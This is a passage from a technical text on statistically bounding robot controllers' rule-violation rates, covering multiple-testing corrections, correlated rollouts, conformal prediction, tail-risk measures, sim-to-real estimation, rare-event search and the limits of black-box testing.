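If an assessor calculates a separate bound for each of eight rules, with a 5% chance of error for each, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 40%. If the errors were independent, it would be 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of rules, so each of the eight bounds has to hold with 99.375% confidence. For a rule with no violations in 100 rollouts, this raises the bound from 3.0% to 4.9%.

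The correction has to include every rule the assessor tested. Someone who tests 20 rules and publishes the best eight has to divide by 20. The same applies if a company tests several controllers and advertises the one with the best result.

### Repeated rollouts of the same task

Most benchmarks repeat a small number of tasks. For each policy and LIBERO suite, Fan and colleagues ran 20 episodes on each of ten tasks. They report 95% Wilson intervals for their rates, using a standard approximation that treats the 200 rollouts as independent.

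Rollouts of the same task tend to go well or badly together. In Fan and colleagues' training experiment, 24 of the original policy's 29 unsafe successes came from two of the ten tasks. If r is the correlation between two rollouts of the same task, and there are m rollouts per task, then n rollouts contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose that the 24 were split evenly between the two tasks, and the other five among the remaining eight. The correlation would then be about 0.4, and the 200 rollouts would be worth about 23. The policy's safety rate was 85%. The 95% interval is 79% to 89% with 200 independent rollouts, but roughly 66% to 94% with 23.

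Running more rollouts on the same tasks barely helps. With the same correlation, 200 rollouts on each of the ten tasks would give about as much information as 25 independent rollouts, while 20 rollouts on each of 100 tasks would give about as much as 230.

The ordinary interval is fine if the robot will only ever do these ten tasks, equally often. But if the tasks stand for household work in general, the number of tasks matters most. Suppose a robot completes all 200 rollouts without a violation. The upper bound on the probability of a violation is then 1.5% for these ten tasks. But ten tasks are too few to rule out that the robot regularly breaks the rules on as many as 26% of new tasks.

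### The worst value so far

The lowest robustness value in a test, which Sakano and colleagues report as LRV, lets an assessor bound the chance that the next rollout will score lower. If the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the N recorded values and the next one is equally likely, each value has the same chance of being the lowest. The next value therefore has a probability of 1/(N + 1) of falling below the previous minimum, or less if values can tie. After 100 rollouts of the retrained TurtleBot3, the deepest lingering violation was −0.23, so the chance that the next rollout goes deeper is at most 1%.

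This 1% is an average over all the sets of 100 rollouts that the assessor might have recorded. The chance is higher if the recorded set missed the bad cases. To bound the chance for the minimum actually recorded, the assessor also needs a confidence level. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2023) uses the result that, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, at most a share ε of future rollouts will fall below the minimum of N recorded ones. This is the binomial bound for zero violations, with "below the minimum" in place of "violation".

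Krasowski and colleagues applied it to a mobile robot that has to evade a moving obstacle in a prescribed way. They ran the learned controller 50 times and got a lowest value of 0.221. With ε = 0.05, the confidence is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. Nine more rollouts would have raised it above 95%. Their measure is −1 for any violation and otherwise a score for reaching the goal quickly, so a lowest value of 0.221 shows that all 50 runs complied but does not measure how close the robot came to a violation.

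A new run can also fall below the lowest value recorded so far. Krasowski and colleagues show a trajectory of the learned controller on the Robotarium, a testbed of real robots that researchers can use remotely. Its value is 0.114, about half the earlier minimum. This is consistent with the statement, since up to 5% of runs may fall below that minimum.

### Conformal prediction

The argument about ranks also works for values other than the minimum. The probability that the next value falls below the k-th lowest of N is at most k/(N + 1). With 100 rollouts and a permitted error of 5%, the assessor can use the fifth lowest value, since 5/101 is just under 5%. With fewer than 19 rollouts, no recorded value is low enough to guarantee a 5% error.

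Conformal prediction applies this reasoning to prediction errors. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) uses it for monitors that predict how a run will continue. Suppose a program uses the first half of each run to predict the final robustness value. The assessor tries it on 100 recorded runs and records how much too high each prediction was. If the fifth largest of these errors is 0.12 m, and the program predicts 0.30 m for a new run, the final value will be at least 0.18 m with a probability of about 95%. This guarantee holds even if the program is a neural network that nobody understands, but if it predicts badly, the errors are large and the bound is too low to be useful.

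The guarantee holds only if the recorded runs and future runs are exchangeable. It fails if the developer retrains the controller after the 100 runs, or if the robot moves to a building with narrower corridors. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) adapts the approach to such changes.

### Tail risk and the racing car

An assessor may want to know how bad the worst tenth of runs are, without relying on a single run. Cleaveland and colleagues use two measures from finance for this, after reversing the sign of the robustness value so that a higher number means more risk. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level 0.9 is the number that 90% of runs do not exceed. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst 10%. If the VaR is −0.05 m, at least 90% of runs comply with 5 cm or more to spare.

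To allow for chance, Cleaveland and colleagues read the VaR at a slightly higher level than 0.9. The increase for N runs and an error probability δ is

c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N )

With 50,000 runs and δ = 0.05, c is 0.016, so the bound is the value that 91.6% of the recorded runs do not exceed. With 100 runs, c would be 0.26, which would put the level above 100%, so the formula would give no bound. It needs about 890 runs to bound the 90% quantile. The simpler argument about the minimum needs only 29, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ is just over 95%, but it uses the worst run as the bound and may greatly overstate the VaR.

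Cleaveland and colleagues tested six neural network controllers for an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to get around a corner in a hallway without touching the walls. The controllers steered using 21 lidar distances. The researchers simulated each controller 50,000 times with each of three lidar models: an idealised lidar; one with five randomly chosen rays missing, as happens with reflective surfaces; and a neural network that imitates recordings from a real lidar. The table gives the upper bounds on the VaR. Negative values are safe.

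| Controller | Idealised lidar | Five missing rays | Imitated real lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 |

All six controllers looked safe with the idealised lidar, and all six were unsafe with the other two. A positive number means that more than 8% of the 50,000 runs broke the rule. The ranking also changed between the idealised and imitated lidars. Controller 1 went from safest to riskiest, and controller 6 went from second riskiest to safest. With so many runs, chance explains almost none of these differences, but each estimate is precise only for the lidar model that was used to produce it.

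The CVaR was a better guide than the VaR to controller 4's risk. With missing rays, controller 4 had the lowest VaR, but the worst tenth of its runs were worse on average than those of controllers 5 and 6 (0.106 against 0.095 and 0.078). With the imitated lidar, it was clearly riskier than those two controllers on both measures. In a second experiment, with an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, the controllers that were riskier in a simple model were also riskier in a detailed simulator, so rankings do sometimes carry over.

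### Comparing two policies with fewer rollouts

Deciding which of two policies is better can take far fewer rollouts than bounding a small probability. An assessor would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but running an ordinary significance test after every rollout and stopping at the first significant result will often lead them to find a difference that doesn't exist.

Snyder and colleagues avoid this with a test called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1. In each round, both policies do one rollout and get scores r₀ and r₁ between 0 and 1. The test multiplies the stake by

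1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, chosen before the round. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The assessor can therefore check after every round and declare the new policy better once the stake reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and scores of 0 or 1, this would take eight rounds if the new policy succeeded and the old one failed in all of them. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as results come in.

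Snyder and colleagues replayed data from an earlier study that compared a pretrained policy with one trained from scratch for each task. The full study had 2,000 simulated rollouts and 500 on hardware. The best sequential test for plain success or failure was STEP, which *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced. N-SCORE instead used partial credit for completed subtasks.

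| | Full study | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rollouts | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Hardware rollouts | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The saving comes mostly from the partial scores. An older betting method that used the same scores needed 604 and 260 rollouts. The percentages also depend on the size of the full study. Snyder and colleagues call its number of hardware runs, 50 per policy and task, arbitrary. In each setting, one of the five tasks was still undecided after all the runs.

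N-SCORE requires scores with fixed limits. The severity score that Fan and colleagues give each rollout runs from 0 to 1, so an assessor could use it with N-SCORE to find which of two policies has milder violations. This would only compare the two policies, and the one with milder violations may still be dangerous.

### Adding simulated rollouts to real ones

Simulated rollouts are easy to run in large numbers but may be wrong, and real ones take more time and work. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) combines them by running some situations both in simulation and on the real robot. It corrects the average simulated score by adding the average difference, real minus simulated, in these paired runs. If a policy averages 0.80 in simulation, and its real score is 0.06 lower on average in the pairs, the estimate is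 0.74.

They took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 real trials alone, the 90% confidence interval for its average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed it to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the real trials needed to get an interval that narrow without simulation. The paired real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. For a second policy, π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position for π₀, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped.

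Extra simulated runs can narrow the interval only so far, because they make the simulated average more precise but not the correction. A second 2026 paper, *Beyond Binary Success*, uses a version of the method for fine-grained manipulation, with the same limit.

The floor is a serious obstacle when violations are rare. Suppose a gripper drops an object in 1 of 100 real runs and never in simulation. There is a 55% chance that the 60 pairs contain no drop, in which case the correction would be zero. Adding simulated runs can't bring the bound on such failures much below the 5% that 60 clean real runs give. The correlation may also be poor for force rules, since simulated force peaks are partly an artefact of the physics engine.

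*Sim2Val* (2025) tries to strengthen a weak correlation between simulated and real errors. In 200 paired tests of a four-legged robot that had to walk at a given speed, the correlation was only 0.07. After a program had learned from 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated one, the correlation was 0.62. *Sim2Val* reports the gain as equivalent to 38% more real tests. However, the variance of the estimate fell by only 6%, a reduction that would normally take about 6% more tests. The larger figure seems to come from comparing the 200 tests with the 145 that the combined method needs to break even.

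Learned simulators, which generate the camera images a robot would see, could further reduce the resources needed for simulated runs. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated a real-world comparison of eight policies in such a simulator, using 100 hours of computing time on H100 graphics processors. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, scored the results, and the ranking closely matched the real one. But a ranking by task performance doesn't give a violation rate, and contact forces can't be checked because the generated images don't include them.

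### The infeasibility argument

Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can establish a very low failure rate. They consider a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

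The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In a 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars. Road accidents in the US killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

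Repairing each fault and continuing the test doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain are the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures. The risk of new faults is a bigger problem for learned controllers than for conventional software, because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on any input.

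Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time is 1.3 years. Robots might fit this exception when tested in simulation, and methods that concentrate on rare events can reduce the number of runs further, but the results are valid only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the relevant failures accurately.

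How much the argument matters for robots depends on the violation rate they need. One violation in a million one-minute rollouts is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Butler and Finelli call this moderate reliability, and 100 real robots could test for it in three weeks. That rate may be good enough for a rule about nudging bowls, but if the rule is about striking a person hard enough to kill, a company with 100,000 robots working eight hours a day would expect 48 violations a day. Littlewood and Strigini also note that the requirement can be modest where the alternative is poor. For example, a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk, because human surgeons fail fairly often.

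### Prior evidence and graded deployment

One reply is that an assessor usually has evidence besides the test, such as earlier versions of the controller, knowledge of how it was built, and separate protective devices. Bayes' theorem shows how to combine this evidence with the test results. Suppose that, before testing, an assessor thinks the controller violates a rule in either 1% of rollouts or one in a million, with equal probability. After only 500 rollouts without a violation, the probability of the 1% rate falls from 50% to 0.7%.

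But it is strong only because the assessor excluded every rate in between. If the worse possibility is one in 10,000 instead of 1%, 500 clean rollouts reduce its probability only from 50% to 49%. The prior evidence has to exclude such rates, and little evidence about a neural network could do so. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can demonstrate higher dependability by combining different kinds of evidence, but conclude that the improvement is too small for the most critical systems.

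A protective device, such as a force limiter, can relax the failure rate required of the controller itself. If the controller presses too hard once in 1,000 runs, and the limiter fails to stop it once in 1,000 such cases, the combined rate is one in a million runs. Multiplying the rates this way requires evidence that the limiter works in the situations where the controller fails. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side, because one cannot assume that the programs fail independently.

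The other reply is to collect the rollouts during deployment. A company might start with 100 clean test runs, which give a bound of 3%. It could then place ten supervised robots in homes, each doing 100 tasks a day. After 30 days without a violation, the bound would be one in 10,000. Another 30 clean days with 1,000 robots would bring it to one in a million.

If the whole fleet stops at the first violation, each stage causes at most about one violation, even if the true rate is much higher than hoped. The plan is therefore reasonable if a violation means a broken cup, but not if it could mean a death, unless speed limits, light arms or a supervisor with a stop button keep the worst outcome mild in the early stages. Removing those protections later changes the conditions, so the earlier runs are weaker evidence. The company also has to detect violations in homes that lack a simulator's sensors,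 and restart its count after every update to the controller.

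## Which situations the rollouts cover

A bound on the violation rate holds only for the conditions from which the assessors drew their rollouts. Applying it to actual use requires the sixth premise, that the test has the same mix of conditions as actual use. For example, a thousand rollouts in one kitchen can give a precise violation rate for that kitchen but very little information about the rate in another.

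### What varies between rollouts

Two rollouts of the same controller can differ for three reasons. The controller may choose its actions partly at random. The starting conditions, such as the positions of the robot, the objects and the goal, may differ. The environment may also differ, for example in its walls, lighting, floor friction or the people in it.

In the racing experiment of Sakano and colleagues, the runs differed only because of the controller's randomness. The retrained kart's 99% rate of returning to the track therefore applies to one empty track under fixed conditions. If the controller and the game had involved no randomness, all 100 traces would have been identical, and 99 of them would have added no information. The TurtleBot3 always started in the middle of the arena, with the obstacles in the same places, but its goal changed at random, so its rates are averages over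 many goals in a single arrangement of obstacles.

The violation probability in use is a weighted average:

p = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

Here hᵢ is the share of use in environment i, and vᵢ is the probability of a violation there. If the kart breaks the rule in 1% of runs on the tested track and 40% on another, and spends half its time on each, its overall violation rate is 20.5%. Another 10,000 runs on the tested track would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not measure the violation rate on the other track.

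The shares also depend on which users the assessor is considering. A manufacturer may care about the average over all its customers, but someone who drives only on the second track faces a rate of 40%.

### Three tasks for a validator

Corso and colleagues use the term "disturbance", written x, for anything outside the controller that a validator can vary, such as a starting position, a burst of sensor noise or the whole path of a pedestrian. Running the controller under x produces a trace f(x), and ψ is the set of traces that satisfy the rule. The likelihood of x in the real environment is p(x).

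| Task | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Find an x with f(x) ∉ ψ | One way in which the controller can violate the rule |
| Most-likely failure analysis | Maximise p(x), subject to f(x) ∉ ψ | The violation most likely to occur in use |
| Failure probability estimation | Calculate the probability that f(x) ∉ ψ when x follows p | How often violations occur in use |

Unlike the other two tasks, falsification doesn't need p(x), so a validator who knows nothing about how people will use the robot can still do it.

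Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. At each timestep, the search receives the logarithm of that step's probability as a reward, and it is penalised if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failing run scores highest. Suppose a robot hits a wall either after ten sensor dropouts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or after one wheel slip with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If everything else is equal, the slip should score higher, because the ten dropouts together have a probability of only 1 in 10 billion.

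The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total risk. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 other failures each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the total is about 1%, a hundred times the probability of the most likely failure.

### A search that uses the robustness value

Trying disturbances at random is inefficient if violations are rare. Since the robustness value measures how close a run came to a violation, a search can use it to move towards dangerous conditions. Simulated annealing, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues describe, does this as follows:

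1. Choose a disturbance x at random, run the controller and calculate the robustness value ρ(x).
2. Change x slightly at random to get x′, and run the controller again.
3. If ρ(x′) is negative, stop and report the violation.
4. Otherwise, replace x with x′ if the value fell. If it rose, replace x with a probability of exp(−β[ρ(x′) − ρ(x)]).
5. Go back to step 2 until the search finds a violation or the budget runs out.

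Suppose a robot passes an obstacle with a margin of 0.30 m, and β is 20. If moving the obstacle reduces the margin to 0.25 m, the search always accepts the new position. If the margin rises to 0.34 m, the probability of acceptance is 45%, and if it rises to 0.50 m, the probability is 2%. Accepting some positions with larger margins lets the search leave a spot where every small change increases the margin even though a violation exists further away. Typically, β is adjusted so that the search accepts about half of all changes.

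The search depends on the robustness value for guidance. If a predicate is only true or false, the value may stay the same until the violation occurs, giving the search no direction. When variables have different units, the one with the largest numbers can dominate the value and send the search in the wrong direction. If the controller acts at random, a low value may be due to chance. Bayesian optimisation accounts for this by fitting a statistical model to all the runs so far, including their noise.

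Language models can also propose the next disturbance. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model the names of the inputs and outputs, the recorded signals and the moment that determined the robustness value. Names such as "brake" let the model use general knowledge about what is dangerous, which an ordinary optimiser lacks.

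### Mapping where a controller complies

A validator may also want to know where the controller complies comfortably and where it only just complies. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, choose rollouts so as to build a map of robustness values over a range of conditions. They begin with 50 rollouts spread evenly over the range and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value under untried conditions and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The next rollout uses the conditions with the highest value of

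αe² + (1 − α)s²

where s² is the uncertainty and e² is an estimate of the model's error. To get e², they take the nearest rollout already done, refit the model without it and check how badly the model predicts it. The weight α rises when the latest prediction was worse than expected, which concentrates rollouts where the model is wrong. After each rollout they update the model. (Their robustness value uses averages instead of extremes, but its sign still matches the verdict.)

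The adaptive method was compared with random and evenly spaced rollouts on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 10 to 200 rollouts. When the arm had to reach a cube, the adaptive method produced a more accurate map at most budgets. When the arm had to carry cubes weighing between 20 and 70 g, the method did about as well as even spacing. As the cube gets heavier, it slips at different stages of the movement, so the robustness value jumps, whereas the model predicts similar values for similar weights.

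The third task used a learned controller that knocks a puck towards a goal on a table. Innes and Ramamoorthy reduced the table's friction from 0.1 to 0.06 and mapped the results for different goal positions. The map predicted violations for goals on the far side, where the puck slid off the table. It also showed an unexpected patch of violations in one corner, where the arm hit the puck too hard and couldn't get behind it quickly enough to correct the shot.

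This would be useful for retraining, but the experiments varied only one or two parameters at a time, and Corso and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters. The share of the map with negative values also isn't a violation rate, because people may choose goals in some areas more often than in others. The corner might cover 5% of the table but hold half of the goals that people choose.

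### Why a search result is not a rate

Suppose a search finds its first violation on run 40. Reporting one violation in 40 runs, or 2.5%, would be meaningless, because a better search might have found the same violation on run 10, which would give 10% for the same controller.

The same problem arises whenever assessors deliberately test dangerous conditions more often than those conditions occur in use. Suppose a search has shown that a robot sometimes hits table legs on wet floors. The assessors then run 1,000 new rollouts, half of them on wet floors, although only 1% of the robot's use is on wet floors.

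| Floor | Share of use | Share of test | Weight | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99% | 50% | 0.99/0.50 = 1.98 | 500 | 0 |
| Wet | 1% | 50% | 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 | 500 | 100 |

The robot violated the rule in 10% of the test runs. Importance sampling corrects this figure by giving each run a weight, which is the probability of its conditions in use, p(x), divided by their probability in the test, q(x). The estimate is the sum of the weights of the violating runs, divided by the number of runs:

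(100 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.2%

If dry floors never cause violations, this estimate is about as precise as one from 55,000 rollouts with wet and dry floors in the proportions found in use. But the test can't rule out violations on dry floors, where the robot spends nearly all its time. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.6% there. A single violation on a dry floor would have raised the estimate from 0.2% to 0.4%, since it would count as much as 99 violations on wet floors. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning that the test distribution was a poor choice.

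The method also requires q(x) to be above zero for every condition that can occur in use and cause a violation. If the assessors had left out carpets, no weighting could account for violations on carpet. The assessors must know p(x) too. If wet floors make up 3% of use instead of 1%, the same 100 violations give an estimate of 0.6%.

In simulated annealing, each run depends on the results of earlier ones, so there is no fixed q(x) from which to calculate weights. The assessors can use the search results to choose q(x), as in the example, but they need new rollouts for the estimate.

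Multilevel splitting uses the robustness value to estimate very small probabilities in stages. The validator runs 1,000 disturbances drawn from p(x) and keeps the 100 with the lowest values. They copy these to get back to 1,000, then change each copy in several small random steps. The steps are designed so that the disturbances still follow p(x), but only where the robustness value is no higher than the highest of the first 100. The validator then keeps the 100 with the lowest new values and repeats the process. Each stage reaches conditions about ten times rarer than the last, so six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. With ten random steps per copy, this takes about 51,000 simulated runs, compared with the three million failure-free runs needed for a simple bound at that level. The estimate can still be too low if the random steps never reach a second kind of failure.

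Corso and colleagues describe another way to find rare failures in a learned controller. It uses earlier versions of the controller from the same training, which fail more often but in related ways. A validator can learn from these versions which conditions are dangerous and focus on those conditions when testing the final version. An outside assessor can do this only if the developer hands over the earlier versions.

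### How results change with the scene

The mix of conditions matters because a controller's success rate can differ greatly between them, as recent tests of VLAs show. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, changing one kind of condition at a time. In the unchanged tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of runs and π0 in 94.2%. The table gives their success rates after each change, along with those of a newer policy from *JevVLA* (2026), which was tested on 10,030 tasks from the same benchmark.

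| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | JevVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or field of view | 59.7% | 15.8% | 76.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 65.6% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 84.1% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 81.3% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 87.9% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 87.0% |

The newer policy is much less sensitive to the camera and the starting pose, but not every recent policy is. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy called w²VLA lost only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. When the layout changed, it lost 21.3 points because it couldn't adapt its movements well enough, even though a separate component gave it the correct positions of the moved objects.

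How much each weakness matters depends on how the robot is used. A manufacturer can fix the camera in place and make the arm start every task from the same pose, but can't prevent owners from moving their cups.

A policy can also pass one of these tests by ignoring the input that the test varies. Rewording the instructions had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, so Fei and colleagues removed them altogether, and its success rate hardly changed in the suite of tasks about picking up different objects. When they changed the instruction and the goal from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, because policies often still went for the soup. An assessor who only reworded the instructions would have concluded that the policy understood them well.

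*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and faulty position readings. Each disturbance had three levels of severity, and each policy ran 40 tasks with five random seeds at every level. The study compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one with the same task and seed, for a total of 93,800 rollouts.

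Disturbances lowered success rates from 79–97% to 39.7–62.7%. They also changed the ranking. AVA-VLA was slightly ahead of CogACT without disturbances (95% against 94%) but well behind with them (49.7% against 58.3%). Some policies failed abruptly as a disturbance grew stronger. For example, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur but only 0.5% with strong blur. OpenVLA-OFT almost never succeeded when the instruction contained distracting text, so it is hard to say that this policy ignores language in general.

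These averages count every kind of disturbance and every level of severity equally, so they are not success rates for any real place. If disturbances like these affected only 5% of a robot's runs, π0.5 would succeed in about 95.3% of all runs, not 62.7%. An assessor who knows how often each disturbance occurs in use can calculate a weighted average from the separate results.

The results also measure only task success, and a robot can fail without doing damage, for example by stopping when its camera image is blurred. Figures from Fan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect on safety. Their tabletop policies violated a rule in about 56% of failures and 19% of successes. If those shares stayed the same, the fall in π0.5's success rate would raise its violation rate from 20% to 33%. The shares could easily change, though, so an audit would have to apply the safety rules to the disturbed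 rollouts.

### Several changes at once

Chen and colleagues apply one disturbance per run, but a real kitchen can be dark, cluttered and unfamiliar at the same time. Fei and colleagues define a measure of whether two changes make each other worse. For every combination of the two changes, they divide its success rate by the sum of all four success rates. The gap is

Δ = P(both) − P(first) × P(second)

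where P(both) is the share for the two changes together, and P(first) and P(second) are the total shares for the combinations that include each change.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of normal runs and in 60% with either change alone. Each change reduces success by a third, so if the effects are independent, success with both is 40%. The four rates add up to 2.5, so P(both) is 0.4/2.5 = 0.16, and P(first) and P(second) are each (0.6 + 0.4)/2.5 = 0.4. Δ is therefore 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0. If success with both changes is only 20%, Δ is −0.03, so the combination is harder than expected from testing each change separately.

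Testing all combinations quickly becomes impractical. The 22 disturbances at three levels give 66 settings, but there are 2,079 ways to combine two different disturbances. At 200 runs each, testing a single policy on these pairs alone would take 415,800 runs. *Colosseum V2* (2026), another benchmark for VLAs, includes a condition that applies all its changes together. This is a hard test, but a failure doesn't show which combination was responsible.

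### Measuring coverage

A validator who doesn't know p(x) can at least measure how well the tests cover the range of possible conditions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes several such measures.

One coverage measure is based on dispersion, the size of the largest gap between tests. To calculate an average version, the validator lays a grid over the conditions, measures the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, and caps each distance at the grid spacing δ. The coverage is 1 minus the average capped distance divided by δ. Suppose an obstacle can be 0 to 4 m from the robot's starting point, and the tests place it at 0, 1 and 2 m. With grid points every metre, the capped distances are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 m, so the coverage is 60%. With grid points every half metre, the same tests give only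 33%, so a coverage percentage means little without the grid.

Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. The validator compares each region's share of the tests with its share of the volume, and the star discrepancy is the largest difference. If 80% of the tests lie in a region that makes up 25% of the volume, the discrepancy is at least 0.55. A value near zero means that the tests leave no region thinly covered, which is useful when looking for failures. Spreading tests evenly doesn't make them representative of real use, which is rarely even, since a household robot, for example, may spend most of its time near one table.

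In long runs, so many disturbances are possible that it can be easier to measure which states the robot and its surroundings have reached. Some states may be impossible to reach, so this coverage may never get close to 100%. Validators can instead stop when further tests hardly increase coverage. But coverage may also stop growing because the tests keep repeating similar situations.

All these measures apply only to the conditions that testers chose to vary. For example, a test that includes every combination of lighting and layout can reach 100% coverage even if no dog appears in any rollout.

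### Whether a list of scenarios can be complete

No list of scenarios will ever include everything that happens in people's homes, but a low violation rate only requires that the missing situations are rare in total. If they make up a share u of use, they add at most u to the overall rate, even if the controller violates a rule in every one of them.

An assessor can estimate u from a random sample of real use. The Good–Turing estimate puts the probability that the next situation will be of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of situations seen. If 30 kinds of job occur only once in a sample of 2,000 household jobs, about 1.5% of future jobs will be of a kind not yet seen. Even if the controller never violated a rule in the known kinds, its overall violation rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

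This answers the objection for moderate rates but not for very low ones. To claim a rate of one in a million without evidence about the missing situations, the assessor would have to show that they make up less than a millionth of use, which takes millions of observations. The estimate also depends on how finely the assessor divides jobs into kinds. If "put a cup on the table" is one kind, putting down a cup of boiling water beside a child may not count as new.

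Alternatively, a manufacturer can limit its safety claim to a stated range of conditions and tell buyers about the limit. Innes and Ramamoorthy's description of a testing problem includes the range in which the controller has to work, such as containers within 1 m of the robot and objects weighing 50 to 100 g. The manufacturer can test a range like this much more thoroughly than "any home". The robot then needs a reliable way to detect that it has left the range, for example by weighing an object at the start of a lift, and a safe way to stop.

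## What observation from outside cannot establish

Even if a test has the right mix of rooms, objects and instructions, a controller may behave differently in use. The seventh premise, that the controller acts the same way in the same situation, rules this out. A controller that doesn't change can act differently only if it receives different inputs. The premise may therefore fail if the inputs differ in ways that the assessor doesn't count as part of the situation, such as the date, the bare walls of a laboratory or the reflective markers of a motion-capture system.

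### Two controllers with identical traces

The argument against relying on traces has four steps:

1. A checker's verdict depends only on the trace and the formula.
2. The controller affects the trace only through its responses to the inputs that occur during the rollout.
3. Two controllers that respond identically to every input in the test therefore produce the same traces (or, if they act partly at random, the same traces with the same probabilities).
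4. The two controllers may still respond differently to inputs that occur only in use.

Therefore, no checker can tell from the test traces which of the two controllers produced them, even with better formulas or more precise margins.

The problem is almost as serious if the critical input is rare in the test. Suppose controllers A and B drive a delivery robot and receive its battery level as an input. A never violates the distance rule. B acts exactly like A unless the battery is below 30%, in which case it violates the rule in 40% of runs. Assessors usually recharge the robot between runs, so the battery is below 30% in only 1 of 1,000 test runs, but in half of the runs in use.

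B therefore violates the rule in 20% of runs in use. Yet 500 test rollouts have an 82% chance of containing no violation, and if they contain none, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.6%. That bound is correct for robots with freshly charged batteries, but not for robots in use.

The argument shows only that B is possible. To judge how likely B is, an assessor needs other evidence, such as how the developer trained the controller and whether the controller receives the battery level.

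### The black-box limit theorems

Srivastava calculates how large the resulting error must be when a hidden condition changes the controller's behaviour. The condition is present in a fraction ε of tests and a fraction δ of use, and it changes the expected loss by L. In the battery example, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.5. The loss is the probability of a violation, so L = 0.4.

The first theorem concerns an evaluator who draws m independent tests at random. Whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate the risk in use, the average error for at least one of the two controllers is at least

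(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

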